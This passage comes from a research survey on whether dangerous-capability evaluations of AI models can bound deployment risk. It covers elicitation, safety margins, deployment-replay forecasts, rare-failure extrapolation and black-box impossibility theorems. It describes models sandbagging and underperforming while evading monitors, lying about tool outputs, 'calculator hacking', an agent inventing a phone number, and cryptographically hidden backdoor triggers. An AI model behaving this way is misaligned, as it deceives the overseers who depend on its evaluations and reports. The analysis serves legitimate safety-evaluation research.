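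But runs in h can't confirm the assumption, because the assumption compares h with environments she has not run. An invented case shows how it can fail. Testers remove a model's refusals, hire ten professional hackers to help it, allow 500 million tokens per attempt and leave the network undefended. The model fails all 150 attempts, because every route to the main database requires a login code from an employee's phone. In deployment, an untrained attacker with a tenth of the token budget has a friend at the company who reads out the code, and the model succeeds in 60% of such attempts. If one attempt in twenty has an insider, the deployment rate is at least 0.05 × 60% = 3%, which is above the 2% limit.

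The test was harsher than deployment in skill, budget, refusals and defences, but it lacked a cooperating insider, the one resource that mattered. The evaluator could add an insider to the test, but she would then need to add every other resource that more skill or money can't replace. She could also accept that dominance fails in some share of attempts and treat those like the untested share in a contamination set. With a share of 5% and s(h) = 2%, the limit is 6.9%, which covers the true rate, but she again has to estimate how common the untested environments are.

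A valid bound on the success rate of one attempt may also understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. At AISI's figure of roughly $85 a run, a 2% success rate would mean an average of about $4,250 per success, which many criminals could afford if their failures went unnoticed.

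### Getting the model to do its best

More resources don't help if the model fails to use them. Redwood Research describes two arguments a developer could make to show that a test has drawn out what the model can do.

The simpler one relies on prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. The developer lists reasons the model might underperform: it might be averse to causing harm, imitate how a human would do the task when it knows a better way, or deliberately sandbag. She then argues that helpful-only training removes any habit that shows up across many tasks. A general aversion to harm, for instance, would show up in that training as long as it included some dangerous tasks. The model might still underperform on only a few important tasks, most plausibly by sandbagging on the capability evaluation itself, and she has to argue that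 this is unlikely.

She could point to a model's inability to work out how to sandbag, to scores that follow the trend from smaller models, or to a normal pattern of doing better on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that sandbags on a few tasks risks standing out from that pattern. If it sandbags on many, it has to withstand engineers' efforts to improve its performance on all of them.

Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught. This shows that the model has the ability, but gives no evidence that it sandbags uninstructed. Still, a developer can no longer rule out sandbagging in such a model on the grounds that it is incapable of it.

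Developers also look for signs of sandbagging in test transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This check could miss a model that holds back without leaving signs in its transcript.

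The second argument relies on fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measures it on another. For this to remove underperformance, three things have to be true:

- If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- Holding back during training earns a lower reward or a higher loss.
- When that happens, training removes the habit.

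The first premise is weak when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model holds back only on the task of colluding with another model, that task has an even chance of landing in the test set, and the model would then never be trained on it. Developers may also make the two sets differ on purpose, because training directly on a dangerous task could teach the model a skill it didn't have. The model could then hold back only on the kind of task used for testing. Even if the tasks match, a model that can recognise its own writing could copy human demonstrations faithfully in training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

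The second premise depends on people being able to recognise good work. Graders might give a mediocre strategy full marks because they can't recognise a better one, and demonstrators can't demonstrate a strategy they haven't thought of. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to imitate those humans might do worse than one using its own methods. Developers can compensate with more effort, for instance by having a person spend a week judging an action that took the model five minutes, but this stops working once models are far enough ahead of people.

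Third, demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. If the model only rarely holds back, doing so barely affects the average loss, so training may not remove the behaviour. Under reinforcement learning, the model could also avoid trying the strategy that works, and so never be rewarded for it. Redwood Research thinks this could often be easy to fix, because a person can propose the strategy and check that the model follows it.

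Researchers can test the whole procedure by training models to hide an ability and checking whether elicitation recovers it. Success is encouraging, but it shows only that the procedure finds abilities the researchers already knew about. A model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to might respond differently to elicitation.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which accepts evaluations only as lower bounds, argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. In its example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of cases in a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. After another team gave the model better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with repeated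 attempts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent" of its models' capabilities. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. Yet it regards any single round of such testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use.

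AI Lab Watch's review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that the whole point of these tests is to get an upper bound. A developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much the result would rise with better elicitation. The review criticizes OpenAI's framework for not mentioning such a buffer.

It is hard to choose the size of the buffer. An evaluator who saw GPT-4 Turbo's 5% and multiplied it by three would have reported a limit of 15%, far below the 71% that followed. She would have needed a factor of about 14, which would turn a 2% limit into 28%. If the measured rate is zero, multiplying it still gives zero, so she would have to apply the buffer to the statistical upper limit or add a fixed amount.

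The margin also has to cover improvements that arrive after the test, and no developer can simulate everything the machine-learning community might invent later. Redwood Research proposes periodic re-testing, which eases this problem because each result only has to cover a "stationary" deployment, one that stays fixed until the next test. Anthropic similarly expects to publish a risk report covering its models' capabilities and its safeguards every three to six months.

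Re-testing protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result. If the model runs only on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are public or stolen, neither is possible, so the safety margin has to cover whatever techniques people invent for as long as copies remain in use.

### Advantages that attackers lack

The same critics, Barnett and Thiergart, allow one exception, misuse by people. An attacker also has to elicit the capability, so evaluators need only find as much of it as the attacker does, rather than the model's true limit. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that evaluators could justify assuming they have done so if they had resources that outsiders lack. For example, evaluators might have a model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public has only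 monitored access through the developer's servers.

This advantage depends on security, because attackers who get the weights can fine-tune the model too. It also depends on who the attackers are. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but a state may have more money and better specialists, and its abilities are secret, so outsiders can't check the comparison. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that current evaluations very probably fall short even where the approach could work in principle, because they miss ways of causing harm or fail to elicit the model's full capabilities.

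Barnett and Thiergart don't extend the exception to a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human has discovered. They see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation in that case. Redwood Research treats this as an empirical question and expects that training would often remove sandbagging, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. On either view, an upper bound on what human attackers can do with a model is better supported than an upper bound on what the model might do by itself.

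Even for misuse, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats testing a model before adding safeguards as only an approximation of the worst case. Such testing estimates what an adversary with unrestricted access could do, but nobody can be sure of having elicited everything the model can do.

### The method in use

One of the most thorough published attempts is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and used OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods to improve its performance in each field. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect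 specialist training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model produced no further gain on two biology tests, which is some evidence that no easy improvements remained.

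By describing the attacker, Wallace and colleagues made clear which deployments their result was meant to cover. They also had better training methods than most attackers have. But the conditions a public model faces can change after its release. If someone finds a much better way to retrain gpt-oss, OpenAI can repeat the tests but can't take the model back.

It is harder to make human trials harsher than deployment, especially in how much time participants get. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, whereas a real group could spend months. Some had a version of Claude without safeguards, and others had only basic internet resources.

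More recent tests also use models without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that refusals lowered scores in red teaming, human trials and some automated biology tests. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version. It also gives outside evaluators a version with safety training, one without it, or both. The helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

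A more awkward problem is that the helpful-only version may be weaker than the released model at the work being tested. The biology and chemistry red teamers found that it made overoptimistic plans, guessed at figures and rarely had novel ideas. Anthropic says that other versions have these faults too, but that they may be more pronounced in helpful-only ones. It also cites weak ideas and poor calibration in concluding that the model is below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If the released model has fewer of these faults, removing the safeguards weakened the model in the respects that support this conclusion, and dominance does not hold. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version, which partly addresses the problem.

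Similarly, a manipulation test on simulated people gives an upper bound only if real people are no easier to manipulate. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the model was trying to influence simulated people. If the Opus 5 test also used simulated people, its reassuring result is open to the same doubt.

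### When the model succeeds anyway

A harsh test is most useful when the model fails it. If the model succeeds 80% of the time when given every advantage, its success rate in deployment could be anything from zero to 80%. Leading models now do well enough for this limitation to matter. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for cybersecurity.

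Developers rely on safeguards for such models, and evaluators can test these safeguards the same way, by giving the attacker every advantage. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect it in production. In one test, the attacker could adapt over several turns and make repeated attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI also reports that AISI's red team found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The team then built custom software to apply the pattern automatically across long conversations.

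OpenAI advises outside evaluators to use the strongest "credible" attack within a defined budget. It warns that evaluators can underestimate how severe misuse could become if the attack is too weak, and overestimate its likelihood or severity if the budget is too large. If performance was still rising when the budget ran out, it asks them to report the capability result as a lower bound. To choose a credible attacker, the evaluator must decide which real attackers the result should cover. She therefore still has to declare an environment set, but no longer needs to assign probabilities to its members.

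## Third position: predict from deployment records and live trials

The first two positions require the evaluator to guess what deployment will look like. The third holds that much of this guesswork is unnecessary, because most new models replace an older one that many people already use, and the developer has records of what those people asked and how the older model replied. The evaluator can sample from these records, run the new model on the sample, and report the rate she finds as a forecast. She is using the previous model's deployment distribution in place of the unknown Q, and she doesn't need to be able to describe that distribution to sample from it.

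Records also contain situations that nobody would have thought to include in a declared set. A forecast is also easier to check than a bound, because a low real rate can show that it was wrong. If an evaluator reports a worst-case rate of 12% and the model succeeds in 1% of real attempts, the bound has held, but nobody learns whether the set was well chosen. If she had forecast 12%, she would know she was off by a factor of twelve and could look for the reason.

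### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on the company's GPT-5 series. They start from conversations that users had with an older model and pick user messages uniformly at random. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for a list of misbehaviours. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once people are using the new model, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

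They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and made forecasts for three releases: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories on the list were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime. The other nine covered evaluation awareness and misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's output.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the replay software and registered new ones on 20 April. The new forecasts came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team later found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made deployment simulation look better.

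### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI could already guess whether a new model would behave worse by using its Challenging Prompts tests. These consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three releases, that gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

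Deployment simulation's advantage is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer in the tests, so the tests showed no change. In the remaining 14 comparisons, where rates changed less, deployment simulation got 8 right and Challenging Prompts got 9. Small changes matter less and are harder to predict, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be small.

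The method also forecasts the rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Over 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

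Williams and colleagues had preregistered a comparison with this no-change rule. If a forecaster predicts a rate p and the graders then find K cases in N replies, her score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

A lower score means her forecast made the actual count less surprising. Deployment simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher score on average. The one-sided test gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence that the simulation beats the no-change rule. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show how this happened.

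| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change rule could not do. But the simulation also forecast a drop in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast, whereas the no-change rule was never off by more than a factor of about five.

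Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety forecast. If a developer had set limits by multiplying every forecast by five, the actual rates would have stayed within them in 19 categories, but the rate of calculator hacking would have been four times its limit.

A second preregistered test compared deployment simulation with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. Deployment simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they made their corrections after seeing the outcomes.

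Rates are only available for behaviours that someone has already named. To look for others, the team runs an automated audit over the replayed conversations. This audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misalignment the team knows of in this traffic, so it is also the audit's only known success. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, and the team concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases, or about 20 in 700,000 conversations. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times, and that there are at most ten new kinds.

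### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast for GPT-5.4 based on GPT-5.2 conversations can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let r(X → Y) be the rate of a behaviour when model X answers openings taken from Y's deployment, and let r(X) be its actual rate in use. Then

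r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)]

Only the conversations differ within the left-hand bracket, and only the environment differs within the right-hand one. The environment is the software that runs the model, its tools and whatever those tools can reach.

Imperfect replay of the deployment environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of about 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and OpenAI's production software, and they say they have since addressed it.

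The replay used real requests and a setup meant to resemble the product, but unintended differences still changed one rate by a factor of eight or more. This matters for the transfer gap because a sandbox for network attacks differs from a real network much more than the replay differed from the product, and some of those differences are deliberate.

The study is weaker evidence that changes in use don't matter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and served the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do. Even within one model's deployment, the median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger than the median change between releases, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues now think it may be better to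 sample only the most recent traffic.

Replay is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and network services, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. When the simulator had all of these resources, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator worked without them.

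That result is encouraging for ordinary coding, but a dangerous-capability test would be harder to simulate. If the agent tried a kind of attack that no earlier session contained, the simulator would have to guess whether it worked, and a plausible but wrong guess could pass the judge.

### Misbehaviour rates and the limits of ability

The main study uses only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anyone automating a network attack would probably use the API or a coding agent, so much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities would be in the excluded traffic.

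Even with complete records, deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, not the most it can do, which is what a dangerous-capability test tries to measure. The forecast of 15.9 replies per 100,000 that help with violent wrongdoing doesn't measure whether any of that help would let a novice do something he otherwise couldn't. If nobody in the sample asked for a 32-step attack on a corporate network, replaying the sample can't show whether the model would complete one. The records also lack attempts that safeguards blocked or that the developer never saw, a problem covered in the section "When deployment data can narrow the set".

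For measuring misbehaviour rates, replay has a clear advantage over purpose-built tests because models rarely recognise it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from evaluations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with about 99% or more in each of six groups of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have little opportunity to behave that way in replay.

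Outside evaluators can't see a developer's records, but they can approximate the method with public data. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, slightly better than chance.

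Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit is serious for severe harms, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations could still happen many times in a large deployment.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test sample. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, whereas a standard test records only whether it did. A prompt that the model almost always refuses might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, while another might have one in a thousand. The highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts give some idea of how high they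 will go in a larger one.

For a prompt with elicitation probability p, define the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect ln S to be close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve:

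ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back to a probability gives p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))), so the logarithm of p(n) shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further factor of ten. It becomes −2 for one prompt in 10,000, −1 for one in 100,000, and −0.5 for one in a million, or a probability of about 32%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but she would expect a deployment with a million prompts to include one that produces a failure about a third of the time.

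The prompts in the main experiments asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

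They also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

From samples of 1,000 prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It therefore accounts for the difference in scale between a test and a deployment, but assumes the transfer gap is zero. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may use it in new ways. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of conveying the same information.

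### Later tests of the extrapolation

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful reply instead of the fixed sentence. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

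They then had another model rewrite 309 harmful queries 25 times each. Innocent-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Using 30% of the rewrites, they accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This was an easy test, though, because a random split would have put rewrites of almost every query in both parts, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of ones already tested.

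Forecasts were less accurate on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took WildChat prompts labeled toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated the prompts for each substance by giving one model a standard instruction. Real prompts are probably more varied, which may be why the forecasts were all too low.

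Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error, measured as the forecast score minus the actual highest score, into

T + C − G, plus a remainder

T is noise from a small sample, and it tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. C arises when the data don't follow a straight line. It is negative when high scores are more common than the fitted line implies, which makes the forecast too low. G is zero or positive, and it appears when deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the sample lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts would miss them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include at least one about 94% of the time.

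In that case, the sample comes from the right distribution but is too small. When the two distributions differ, the error gets an extra term. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this term can be arbitrarily large in a large enough deployment, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions. Limiting that divergence can bound the average success rate, as it did under the first position, but does little to bound the success rate on the single worst prompt. They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of about 14 and 60.

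Other researchers search for rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, and vary them to find more extreme ones. If they keep the top tenth in each of four rounds, the final group represents 0.1^4, or one prompt in 10,000. They could estimate some rare-event probabilities with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts come from a mathematical construction based on another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often anything happens in deployment. The method measures rare responses in more detail, but it gives up the real distribution of prompts, which was the reason for using deployment records.

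### Trials on live services

Deployment records describe what people did with earlier models. Researchers can also give a new model a real task to see what it can do in a real setting. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing standard benchmarks with a few long, realistic trials, partly because an agent in an automated test can fail at an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA.

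The paper uses five dimensions to tell these "open-world evaluations" from benchmarks:

- Does the task involve live users, services or platforms?
- Would it take a person days or weeks, over many connected steps?
- Are there few enough tasks for researchers to examine each one closely?
- Can people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test?
- Do researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs?

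No single answer decides the matter. A long sandboxed project can qualify if it fits the rest of the pattern.

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and follow the app through review. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or an infrastructure failure and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

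The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking for Apple's decision. Partway through, without being told to, the agent changed how it checked and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The logs also showed that it had given Apple a made-up phone number. A pass-or-fail result would not have revealed either action, or the app's faults, such as a sound switch that does nothing.

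This was one success in one attempt. If we treat it as a random trial, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials are hard to repeat and can't reliably rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. Live services also change, and a later agent may find an account of the earlier trial online. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone, so they recommend recording every intervention and publishing the logs and costs.

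An open-world success is still better evidence that the ability carries over to real systems than a sandbox success is. But neither gives a lower bound on s(Q), and an open-world failure may mean only that the researchers ran out of money or patience.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to test this way because the real task would cause harm. Some cyber evaluations have reached outside systems by accident, and "How sandbox results have compared with real settings" covers those incidents. A planned trial needs either a consenting target, which may prepare for the attack, or a harmless task that uses similar skills. Both options bring back part of the proxy problem that live trials were meant to avoid.

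## Fourth position: black-box tests cannot support a bound

Evaluators in the first three positions all work from a model's outputs. According to the fourth position, evaluators cannot bound a dangerous capability from outputs without also assuming something about the model.

Suppose two models give identical answers in every test run. The first could never complete a network attack, while the second completes one whenever a certain condition holds that no test happened to meet. Any formula applied to the test outputs returns the same number for both, so a bound of 2% could be true of the first model and false of the second.

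### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this idea into theorems. In the basic setup, a model's behaviour depends on a hidden yes-or-no condition, which holds with probability ε for a test input and with a higher probability δ for a deployment input. The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the condition holds, in which case its success rate at the dangerous task is higher by L. Its overall success rate in deployment therefore exceeds the safe model's by at least δL.

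Suppose the evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them meets the condition, and she sees just what the safe model would have shown her. However she turns her results into an estimate of the deployment rate, her expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The bound holds because her estimate has to land nearer to one of the two deployment rates, and when the results look the same she can't tell which is right. If she picks the wrong side, which happens about half the time, she is off by at least δL/2. The bound can be doubled, because her errors for the two models must add up to at least δL.

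Suppose the condition holds for one in a million test inputs but one in ten deployment inputs. The chance that 10,000 tests include at least one input where it holds is then about 1%. If the model always succeeds when the condition holds and never otherwise, the two deployment rates are 10% and zero. The theorem gives an expected error of at least 2.5 percentage points, and the tighter argument gives nearly 5. The evaluator would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of including such an input. A developer could afford that many short prompts, but 3 million full-length attack runs would cost about $255 million at AISI's figure of roughly $85 each.

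The theorem rules out an accurate estimate but not an upper limit. After 10,000 clean tests, an evaluator who had declared a total variation set of radius 0.1 would report a worst-case rate of about 10.03%, a limit that holds for both models. If she had instead declared that no environment is more than five times as common in deployment as in the tests, she would report 0.15% and be badly wrong about the second model, because its condition is 100,000 times as common. The clean tests can't help her choose between these sets. If the condition might hold in all of deployment, the only safe limit is 100%.

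### When the evaluator chooses each test

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. A tester who thinks of snow can drive the car in it. Random sampling from a fixed mix is a weak form of testing, so a convincing impossibility result would have to cover an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers.

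Srivastava proves one by scattering the condition at random over all possible inputs. Any input the evaluator picks then has the same chance ε of meeting it, and earlier answers don't help her choose. Her m tests find the condition with probability at most mε, and her expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound contains ε where the earlier one had δ, and in the example the bound falls from 2.5 percentage points to about one part in four million. On average, a condition scattered at random is as rare in deployment as in the tests, so the model is hardly more dangerous than the safe one. Srivastava acknowledges this. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a resourceful tester would miss a condition that is common in deployment.

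Cryptography can make the gap large again. Suppose the condition is that the input contains a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and whoever supplies the deployment inputs has the key. The condition can then hold throughout deployment but practically never in tests, because an evaluator without the key can't find a valid code with any feasible amount of computing. This result rests on standard but unproven assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator has some other way to produce valid codes. It is a serious warning about sabotage, where someone holds the key to a hidden trigger, but it has little bearing on a model whose behavior came from ordinary training.

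### Certifying that a model never fails

A claim about every possible input is harder to support than a claim about an average. Wu and colleagues, whose positive theorems on averages supported the first position, prove this in the same paper as their Theorem 3.10. Let each input be a string of n bits, so that there are 2^n possible inputs, and let the evaluator try to count the inputs on which a model fails. A failure could be, for instance, a reply that gives dangerous help. If she may make T queries and wants a count that is right to within M, no method gives her a 2/3 chance of success on every model when

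T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

In the proof's puzzle, a coin toss decides which model she gets. On heads, the model is perfect. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and is right everywhere else.

An evaluator who follows a fixed plan makes the same T queries whenever every answer comes back correct. The chance that the random block of failures contains one of these queries is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is no more than 1/4. So on tails she sees only correct answers at least 3/4 of the time, and then she has to report the same count as on heads. No number is within M of both zero and 2M + 1, so that count is wrong for at least one of the two models. If it is wrong for the perfect model, she fails at least 1/2 of the time. If it is wrong for the faulty one, she fails at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the time. In both cases, her chance of failing exceeds 1/3.

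An evaluator who chooses tests at random is mixing fixed plans, so on average she does no better than the best of those plans. The faulty model can also be simple. It only needs to check whether its input lies between two numbers, which a very small circuit can do.

With 40-bit inputs and M = 1,000, the limit on T is 2^38/2,001, or about 137 million queries. A tester who makes that many queries can't reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with 2,001.

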